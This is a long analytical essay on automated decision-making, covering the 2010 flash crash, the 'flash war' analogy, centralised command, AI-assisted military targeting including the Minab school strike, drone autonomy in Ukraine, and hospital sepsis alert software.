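On one afternoon in 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The most detailed official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two US market regulators. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth roughly $55,000. In New York time, events ran as follows:

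1. By 2:30 p.m., bad news about European debt had helped push the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
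3. High-frequency traders, whose software trades very rapidly and avoids holding much for long, probably bought the first batches. So did arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the share market.
4. From 2:41 to 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had built up, and traded nearly 140,000 in the process. The higher volume made the fund's algorithm sell faster. The price fell 3 per cent in four minutes.
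5. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.
6. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through. An auction then set a new opening price, which steadied and soon began to rise.

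Just before the halt, the market had almost no buyers left. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME, which runs the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. Several participants caused it by selling a total of 1,100 contracts, less than 2 per cent of the size of the fund's order.

The share market got worse while the E-mini recovered. Many dealers' systems had paused automatically after the sudden fall so that staff could assess whether the prices were errors, whether their firms had reached their risk limits, and whether exchanges would later cancel the trades. Many dealers withdrew completely, while some went back to trading by hand but could cover only a few companies' shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

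With so few buyers, some orders were filled at "stub quotes", prices such as a penny or $100,000 that dealers post only because they must always quote something. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them. But more than 98 per cent of the shares traded in those twenty minutes changed hands within 10 per cent of their earlier price.

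Each participant was following a rule that made sense on its own:

| Participant | Rule | Usual benefit | Effect that afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual fund | Sell 9 per cent of recent volume | Sells more when the market is busy | Sold faster as other firms traded more |
| High-frequency traders | Keep holdings small | Limits losses | Resold what they had just bought |
| Arbitrageurs | Buy the cheaper of two matching assets and sell the other | Keeps prices in line | Spread the fall to shares |
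| Share dealers | Pause after a large price move | Gives staff time to check | Removed many buyers at once |
| Small investors | Sell if the price drops below a set level | Caps a loss | Added sales to a falling market |

The fund's rule shows how much depends on other people's. Let other firms trade B contracts a minute for their own reasons, and let each contract the fund sells lead to m contracts of trading altogether, including the original sale. The fund's sales per minute, s, then settle where s = 0.09(B + ms), which gives

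s = 0.09B/(1 − 0.09m).

If B is 10,000, the fund sells about 990 contracts a minute when m is 1, about 1,640 when m is 5, and 9,000 when m is 10. Once m passes about 11, sales grow every minute until something else stops them. The value of m that afternoon is unknown and probably changed from minute to minute. The fund could not have found m by inspecting its own program.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. Among more than 15,000 accounts, it identifies the intermediaries, which buy and sell all day without holding much, and labels the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, the intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000.

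Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the relation between each group's holdings and price movements changed while prices were falling. It changed for the slower intermediaries but not significantly for the high-frequency traders, who traded much as they had on the three previous days, when there was no crash. They draw no conclusion about cause from this test, because prices and holdings affect each other.

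The fund's order doesn't explain the crash by itself either. The fund sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and roughly 40,000 more by 2:51, while the price was rising rapidly. The same algorithm sold more than twice as fast during the recovery. The fund still bears some responsibility, because it had sold a large order more slowly before. That time it took over five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, partly by hand and partly with algorithms that took price into account.

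Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. They alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, though economists disagree about how much his orders affected the market that day.

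Nobody was running this market from the top, so the crash is not evidence against top-down control. Independent firms each used their own local information, and Hayek's price signals passed between them very quickly, but the market still crashed. A central authority, the exchange, interrupted the crash by halting trading under a rule it had set beforehand. Regulators have since extended such halts, or circuit breakers, to individual shares.

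Buyers still pull back when markets are under stress. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* describes a collapse in standing E-mini orders in the two weeks before 11 April 2025. CME Group has an interest in the matter, but its *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* fairly points out that a market with few standing orders can still work well if dealers replace them quickly, which they did not do for a few seconds in May 2010.

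### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, is among those who have warned of a "flash war". In the usual scenario, two hostile forces deploy systems that react to each other without waiting for human approval. One system mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other fires back, and the fighting spreads before either government has decided to go to war.

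No flash war has ever happened, so this is an argument by analogy. In an essay for CSIS, an American think tank, the strategy scholar James Johnson makes the related argument that false alarms from an algorithm could start a spiral of escalation in unfamiliar settings such as a nuclear crisis. He adds that designers would have to rely on simulations to predict how an enemy would react, because so little real data exists on nuclear war.

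In a simple model of escalation, one side answers every attack with *a* times as much force and the other with *b* times as much, so each full exchange multiplies the intensity of the fighting by *ab*. If both multiples are 1.2, *ab* is 1.44, and ten exchanges make the fighting about 38 times as intense. If the second side's multiple is only 0.7, *ab* is 0.84, and ten exchanges reduce the intensity to about a sixth. Faster machines don't change *a* or *b*, but they give people less time to notice that *ab* is above 1 and change it. Neither side can calculate *ab* in advance, because each side keeps its own multiple secret.

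This is the strongest part of the analogy, since trading firms also keep their rules secret. It is weaker in other ways. Aircraft take time to arrive and ships run out of missiles, so a war at sea can't go through thousands of rounds of attack and response in a minute, although an exchange of cyberattacks might. Opposing governments also usually both want to avoid an accidental war and can order their forces to hold fire.

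Unlike a financial market, a war has no exchange with authority to halt both sides, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. In 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missile launches, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide whether to believe it. He judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. The danger of a flash war therefore depends largely on how many steps of retaliation can happen before someone in Petrov's position has a chance to stop them.

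### The case for the centre

Fighter Command was centralised in 1940, and a looser organisation would probably have done worse, because no squadron could see a whole raid and each sector would have wanted the reserve for itself. People with only a local view cannot share out something scarce as a central controller can.

In *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008), the economists Ricardo Alonso, Wouter Dessein and Niko Matouschek model two divisions that face different conditions, which only their own managers can see. Each division's decision should suit its own conditions but also fit the other division's decision. The managers favour their own divisions and slant what they tell headquarters and each other.

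Headquarters should make the decisions if coordination is important enough and the managers are biased enough. If the managers' interests are closely aligned, local decisions are better no matter how important coordination is. A greater need to coordinate makes managers more candid with each other but their reports to headquarters less reliable.

A simpler version, in which nobody lies, shows the part that information plays. Let local conditions θ₁ and θ₂ vary independently around zero with variance 1, let d₁ and d₂ be the two decisions, and let the organisation lose

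(d₁ − θ₁)² + (d₂ − θ₂)² + 2δ(d₁ − d₂)².

A larger δ means that coordination matters more. The average losses are:

| δ | Centre that sees no local conditions | Units that each suit themselves | Units that share a goal but see only their own conditions | Centre that sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 20.00 | 1.82 | 0.95 |

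Even an uninformed centre does better than selfish units once coordination is important. Units that share a goal do better than an uninformed centre in every row, which is the argument for mission command. A fully informed centre does best, and its advantage over units that share a goal grows with δ.

Supporters of recentralisation think that AI moves organisations towards the last column. Software can combine thousands of reports without layers of staff to read them, and it lets a central system give each unit a different order. Goldfarb and Lindsay's point that specifying judgement in advance centralises control also supports this view. Bar-Yam's limit concerns how much one person can handle, so it applies much less if software does most of the handling. But the person at the top then controls the software's goals and settings, and is no more able than before to follow the individual actions.

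In *Command in War* (1985), the historian Martin van Creveld describes commanders alternating between two ways of coping with uncertainty. They either collected more information at the centre or organised their forces to manage with less. On the Somme in 1916, British generals relied on detailed timetables and telephone lines, and lost touch with the battle once their infantry advanced beyond the wires. By 1918 the Germans were giving small assault units much more freedom. In Vietnam, radios and helicopters let senior American officers direct a company's fight from overhead, while headquarters demanded so much data that the people who had to supply it were overloaded. Van Creveld thought that armies that gave lower ranks more freedom had generally done better.

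Johnson expects AI to encourage both control from the top and independent action by junior leaders, and leaves open which tendency will be stronger. He describes "tactical generals", senior officers who can see so much of the battle that they start to run it in detail, and "strategic corporals", the American general Charles Krulak's phrase for junior leaders whose choices have strategic effects. If generals take over the difficult decisions, junior officers get less practice at them, and then have to make them alone when an enemy jams communications. Junior leaders with too much freedom may alter their software without permission or act against their own government's aims.

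Central control is better than local control when units affect each other strongly, sensors capture most of what local people know, and the information arrives in time for the decision over links that survive an attack. The case for it is stronger still if the units have conflicting interests. If important facts never enter the data, or reach headquarters too late, local control is better. Better technology does not automatically favour central control, because a network that shows a general the whole battle can also show it to the units. If the units share a goal and can see everything, they can in principle work out the same orders themselves.

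An army can test much of this in exercises by cutting the links without warning and comparing the results. Hospitals can often make some decisions centrally and leave others to bedside staff. A central office is well placed to allocate the last intensive-care bed, because giving it to one patient takes it from another. Starting antibiotics for a patient with suspected sepsis hardly affects other wards, and bedside staff have the latest information.

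## Military targeting and battle planning

Armed forces call the steps between finding a target and hitting it the kill chain. In the American version, intelligence analysts and imagery specialists propose a target, targeting officers and lawyers review it, a commander approves it, and a crew launches the weapon. Nearly all of these steps now involve software. The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with the narrower aim of finding objects in drone video.

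Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg reporting. The Pentagon used it in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

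### From sensor to strike

| Step | What the software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | Puts reports from many sources on one map and links those that seem to concern the same object | Keep the records up to date and sort out contradictions |
| Classifying objects | Labels objects in images and gives each label a score | Choose the threshold and check doubtful labels |
| Ranking targets | Sorts candidates by the priorities it has | Set the priorities, add and remove targets |
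| Matching weapons | Lists the aircraft, missiles and support that could deal with each target | Choose among them and notice practical obstacles |
| Drafting plans | Works out routes, fuel, timing and risk | Look for hidden assumptions and compare the plan with its purpose |
| Approving | Passes the target from one reviewer to the next | Lawyers advise and a commander decides |

*Fusing data* means deciding which reports belong together. Suppose a radar detects a vehicle, and a minute later a satellite photographs one 600 metres away. A lorry moving at 10 metres a second could have covered that distance, so the software may link the two reports, though they could be of two different lorries. Buildings are easier to link because they don't move, but their use can change. An old entry that calls a building a barracks will still match the location in today's photograph, and a hurried reader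 may take that match as confirmation that the building is still a barracks.

*Classifying* is the step with public accuracy figures, though they are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, so these figures are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran.

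Even much better software would still need checking when targets are rare. If 100 of 10,000 objects are missile launchers, a model that finds 90 of them and mislabels only 1 per cent of the other objects as launchers will produce 90 correct launcher labels and 99 wrong ones. A model also detects only the categories its developers gave it, so one trained to find launchers and tanks will not identify a playground.

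*Ranking* targets involves much of the judgement in targeting, though it looks like clerical work. Suppose a headquarters gives target A a value of 10 and target B a value of 8. The record for A is eight years old and has a 60 per cent chance of still being right, while B's is recent and has a 95 per cent chance. A list that ignores the age of records puts A first. Multiplying each value by the chance that the record is right gives 6 for A and 7.6 for B, so B should come first. The gap widens if the headquarters also accounts for the harm from hitting the wrong building.

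Computers are well suited to matching weapons to targets because the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of weapons and targets. Ten strike aircraft can be paired with ten targets in more than 3.6 million ways. Standard methods find the best set of pairs in a fraction of a second, provided someone has scored how good each pair would be.

*Drafting plans* adds routes, fuel and timing to those pairings, and the experiments below examine this step. *Approval* remains with people. The Patriot and Aegis air defences can fire automatically in some modes, but under current US targeting doctrine, commanders are responsible for the decision to strike, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes. The New Indian Express reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which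 ran the Iran campaign, said AI helped his staff get through the data and people made the final decisions.

The largest claimed saving is in labour. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported in 2024 that about 20 people using Maven in the 18th Airborne Corps could match the targeting output of a cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This compares the volume of targets but not how many were right, and a staff a hundredth of the size has far fewer people who might notice a wrong target.

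### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force ran three Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments at its Shadow Operations Center in Las Vegas, focused on the middle of the kill chain. Programmers from companies and the Air Force built small software tools, each for one function, and tested them on simulated battle-management problems. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on similar problems, so the Air Force could compare their results with the software's.

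| Experiment | Function | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| First, June 2025 | Identifying objects that may need a response | Average decision time fell sevenfold |
| Second | Matching weapons to targets | Recommendations came 16 times as fast, and there were 30 times as many |
| Third, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | Under 1 minute against about 19; 97 per cent judged viable against 48 |

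The speed and quality figures come from the Air Force and its researchers, as reported by the Dayton Daily News and the trade press. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that in the second experiment, two companies' systems produced over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 for each problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours, so in practice officers will choose from the few that the software ranks highest, perhaps five of the 300 for each problem.

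Captain Steven Mohan, an air-control officer, said the task takes people a long time because he rarely needs just one bomb on one aircraft. He may need two weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence, and a data link between them, and he has to find them all at the same time.

The third experiment produced the numbers that most accounts quote. A viable plan is roughly one that could work with the fuel and forces available, which is a lower standard than a good plan. An article in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, notes that the tool that reached 97 per cent came from a single vendor, which had cleaned up the spreadsheets, put the data into a common format and translated the written material before the software was used. It also notes that the experiment was a two-week sprint, far from use in the field.

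The comparison is also uneven because, in the Air Force's wording, the 97 per cent figure is for the best of the machine solutions and the 48 per cent figure is for what people typically achieved. The two published speeds don't quite agree either, since cutting 19 minutes to under one saves about 95 per cent of the time and the Air Force claims "up to 90%". The weight the quality gap deserves depends on how many plans the judges scored and whether they knew which ones a machine had written.

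Even with these reservations, the gap is large enough that the software probably does draft plans much faster. A headquarters saves less time than the gap suggests, however, because somebody has to check the draft. If an experienced officer needs ten minutes for that, the total is 11 minutes, a little over half of the original 19. If staff also need ten minutes to prepare the data during a battle, the total rises to 21 minutes and no time is saved.

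Participants were enthusiastic but measured. One operator described the output as an "80 percent solution" that planners still had to finish. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said that the tools were not perfect but that users would have liked to have them the next day. She also expects teams of people and machines to outperform either alone. The 97 and 48 per cent figures don't test this, because neither measures a team. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that observers saw no hallucinations, the plausible but false outputs that language models are known for. That is believable given the well-prepared data and narrow task, but it is weak evidence about a real operation where reports are missing or false.

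A follow-up called MASH (the M stands for "Multi") also ran for two weeks, in May 2026. It included members of the Space Force, and the Air Force used its own program to let the companies' separate tools share data and definitions, which partly addresses the data-preparation problem. But errors build up when tools are linked: if three tools in a row are each right 97 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three are right only 91 per cent of the time. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund, a programme director, as saying in July that the analysis was still under way and that early trends "strongly mirror our previous successes", an impression not yet supported by figures.

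### A smaller headquarters, and who should be in it

A military staff exists because no commander can absorb everything relevant to a decision. Each section keeps what the US Army calls a running estimate, a constantly updated assessment of its area, such as enemy forces or fuel. According to the War on the Rocks article, the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without what they need because staff present raw data instead of conclusions. Every new specialty, such as cyber or space, must also coordinate with all the others.

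If software can keep estimates current and draft plans, a headquarters needs fewer people to collect data and assemble slides. A smaller headquarters is also easier to hide, which matters to an army that has watched both sides in Ukraine use drones and long-range missiles to target command posts. The Pentagon is already supplying such tools. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and produces options from the results within seconds, and in August it added a military version of ChatGPT to its internal AI platform.

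The article proposes making the deepest cuts among those who produce information and the smallest among those with the experience to challenge it, and testing this in one headquarters first. An officer's work would shift from building an analysis to questioning one. This is a different skill and in some ways a harder one, because an officer who receives a polished plan after forty seconds has to find weaknesses that they would already know if they had spent three hours on it.

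The proposal is less convincing about how planners would acquire this skill. Suppose a planning staff has 30 junior officers who each stay three years and 10 senior officers who each stay five. Ten juniors finish each year and the staff needs two new seniors, so it can promote the best fifth. If software lets the staff cut its juniors to six, only two finish each year, and it must promote both regardless of ability. They will also have drafted fewer plans themselves. A force could compensate by training planners in simulations or moving them between headquarters, but it would have to pay specifically for training that officers used to get through routine work.

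Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field, which withered over two decades while the American military concentrated on counterterrorism. He could barely find people for targeting jobs as early as 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

A small staff is fragile in other ways too. If each expert is unavailable a tenth of the time, a second expert reduces the time a function has nobody from a tenth to a hundredth. This assumes their absences are independent, but a missile that hits the command post removes both. Networks also fail in war, and officers who always plan with software may be unable to plan without it. An enemy who understands the system can mislead it with decoy vehicles and false signals, without attacking the software itself. The War on the Rocks article notes that Chinese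 procurement documents present decision-support software partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in the officer corps, and it describes headquarters that rely on such software as an inviting target for deception.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, a school day there. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents, asking them to collect their children.

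Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, made the most careful count. It identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported in one version that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, and the Iranian Red Crescent reported a total of 175 dead. Reuters could not independently confirm the toll.

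Strong evidence suggests that the United States struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran, though it has not publicly accepted responsibility and President Trump has said he doesn't think the strike was American. Open-source investigators at Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, by Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues in the New York Times, reported that a preliminary military inquiry had also found the United States responsible.

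Outsiders can also confirm that the building was recognisable as a school. It was once part of the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base, but satellite images show a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, and painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. Reuters found photographs of pupils online and an entry for the school in a local business listing (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*).

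Why the building was on a target list is much less certain. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and nearly everything known about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg and CNN. Most other news stories repeat Bloomberg's or CNN's reporting, so they don't add independent sources. The rest of this account is what those officials said.

American databases were out of date and still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but noted this in an intelligence tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years, and nobody corrected the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. Its partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea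 worsened in 2017, updating the records of critical targets there took more than a year.

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The school's site went into Maven under its old label, along with many other candidates, and came out among the targets recommended for the first day.

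*Few people were checking for risks to civilians.* Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* adds that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had not involved it in planning. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake. One person reviewing 1,000 targets over a hypothetical three twelve-hour days would have about two minutes for each. Ten people dividing the targets between them would have about 22 minutes for each, enough time to look at a recent satellite photograph and search for the address.

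According to Bloomberg's sources, some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. People who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often have a different idea of what such a tool does.

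*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a different account from CNN's sources. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that records needed checking, but senior commanders set the alerts aside to move quickly. In this account, the fault lies with people who overrode a working safeguard. Both accounts could be true if the alerts and Maven's ranking appeared in different places, or if the staff who trusted Maven did not see the alerts.

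The right fix depends on which of these happened. If the staff received no warning, better automatic checks would help. If commanders ignored warnings, adding more will do little unless a flagged target stays off the list until somebody clears it. The alerts may also have been too common to be useful. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old, and an alert that appears on most targets does not help staff identify which one is a school.

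Several stages of human review came after the ranking, and officials told Bloomberg that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. Successive reviews are meant to make such a mistake very unlikely. If five reviewers check independently and each has an even chance of catching a wrong label, it gets past all five only about 3 per cent of the time. If all five consult the same database entry, they tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case the label gets past them half the time, as it would with one reviewer. Adding a sixth reviewer who used the same entry would not help, but giving one of the five a different source of information would.

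Under US doctrine, a commander may order a second check called "target vetting", in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. The procedure is optional, though one former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip it before the first day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this procedure. Shanahan said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

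No public evidence shows that Maven selected the school by itself. The wrong label was years older than the system, and people had missed several chances to correct it. Fast software probably contributed less directly, by increasing the number of targets staff could prepare. If 1 per cent of the records in a database are wrong, a staff that prepares 100 targets for the opening day will include one mistake on average, while a staff that prepares 1,000 will include ten. Listing targets faster without also checking records faster therefore leads to more wrong strikes a day, even if the software makes no errors of its own.

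Automatic checks could reduce that number. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also suggest comparing target lists with public sources such as Google Maps. The Minab school was in a business listing, so such a check might well have found it. If the check flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets, staff would have 50 to examine by hand, which is manageable even in a hurry.

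Later developments have added legal findings but few new facts about the cause. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission's report, which is not binding, found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. By mid-October, the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, and Pentagon officials planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.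 Both houses of Congress have draft provisions that would force its release.

### Ukraine: when the link fails before the time runs out

The Iran campaign used software to produce targets faster. On the front line in Ukraine, armies give decisions to machines mainly because pilots can lose their radio link to a drone. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone from several kilometres away, using video from its camera. Both armies jam these links, often with jammers mounted on the vehicles that the drones are meant to hit.

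Jamming gets worse at the worst moment. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of distance. If the pilot is D away from the drone and the jammer is x away, and both transmit with equal power, the jamming at the drone is stronger than the pilot's signal by a factor of

(D/x)².

Suppose the pilot is 5 kilometres from the target. The factor is 16 when the drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer, and about 2,400 when it is 100 metres away. Good antennas and changing frequency reduce the factor, but it still rises steeply as the drone approaches, so pilots often lose control just before impact.

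Semi-autonomous drones cover that last stretch by themselves. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The software then finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers to keep it in the centre. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are battlefield estimates, and today's figures may be quite different because both sides keep changing their equipment.

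A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres, which is plenty of time for a person to call off an attack. Pilots lose the ability to do so when jamming stops the order from getting through. A human was in the loop because the pilot approved the particular target, but nobody can call off the attack if the vehicle turns out to be an ambulance or a child runs up to it. When jamming is heavy enough to break the link before the pilot has found a target, software has to find the target and identify it, for example as a tank.

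Both armies also counter jamming by flying drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The fibre limits range, adds weight and can snag on trees, but no jammer affects it, and the pilot keeps control until impact. A fibre would not help a ship's crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile, because it would not give them more time to decide.

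## Emergency care, hospital alerts and screening

Most predictive software in hospitals alerts a nurse or doctor to check a patient. Some now determines how many radiologists read a scan, diagnoses eye disease, or selects which acne cream to prescribe. The six uses below are ordered by how much of the decision is automated, from least to most. An implanted defibrillator would rank above all six because it shocks the heart without anyone's approval.

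| Use | Input | Output | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Vital signs, blood tests and history from the patient's record | A risk score, with an alert above a threshold | A nurse or doctor examines the patient and decides on treatment |
| Cardiac-arrest alert | The sound of an emergency call | A warning on the dispatcher's screen | The dispatcher |
| Stroke alert | A scan of the brain's arteries | A message to the whole stroke team at once | Doctors check the scan and decide whether to operate |
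| Mammography triage | X-rays of the breasts | A score that sets the number of readers | One or two radiologists |
| Eye-disease diagnosis | Photographs of the retina | A diagnosis | Clinic staff follow the result |
| Prescribing in Utah | The patient's answers, with pharmacy records or photographs | A prescription | A doctor approves it first or checks it afterwards |

### Sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, which makes the record-keeping software in many American hospitals, released its first sepsis model in 2018. The model was a logistic regression. It multiplied each reading x by a weight w, added the results to a starting value b, and converted the total z into a probability p:

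z = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

In an example with invented weights, a patient with no abnormal readings starts at z = −4, a risk of 1.8 per cent. If a fast pulse adds 0.8, confusion adds 1 and a high white-cell count adds 0.7, z rises to −1.5 and the risk to 18 per cent. If a doctor then orders antibiotics and the order adds another 1.5, the risk rises to 50 per cent, but the alert is useless because the doctor already suspects an infection.

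Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results outside the company's own tests. The best-known of those results came from a 2021 University of Michigan study, also led by Andrew Wong. It measured the model's AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; guessing would give 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63, it caught 33 per cent of cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, as *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports. In other hospitals the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model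 of Sepsis*.

A later test measured how much the model's success depended on what doctors had already worked out. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, gives the model's success rate as 87 per cent on all the data, 63 per cent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 per cent on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These percentages are probably AUCs, in which case 53 per cent is barely better than chance. The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023.

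Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so a fast pulse can count for more in a patient who also has a fever. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

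Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
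| Median lead over clinicians, when right | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and threshold, and it stayed fairly accurate on data from before clinicians had acted. But the same score means different things in different hospitals, so if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of its cases.

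The last row also makes the 60 per cent figure look better than it is. The model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic within that hour. At Michigan the model therefore caught at most about 42 per cent of all cases (0.6 × 0.7). No alert could have come much earlier for the excluded patients, though, because they were septic almost on arrival. The definition of sepsis also required cultures and antibiotics, so the misses do not include patients whose sepsis was never treated.

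The workload is still heavy. Staff must handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within the next 12 hours, which takes roughly two to three hours at five minutes per alert. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduces the number of alerts but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure deaths, so it does not show whether patients did better.

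The best-known claim about deaths concerns TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert system developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes how it worked in practice. At clinicians' request, the software waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which made alerts later but more often right. The clinician then opened a page in the patient's record and entered whether they thought the patient had sepsis. Staff at five hospitals did this for 89 per cent of 31,591 alerts, and for 73 per cent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

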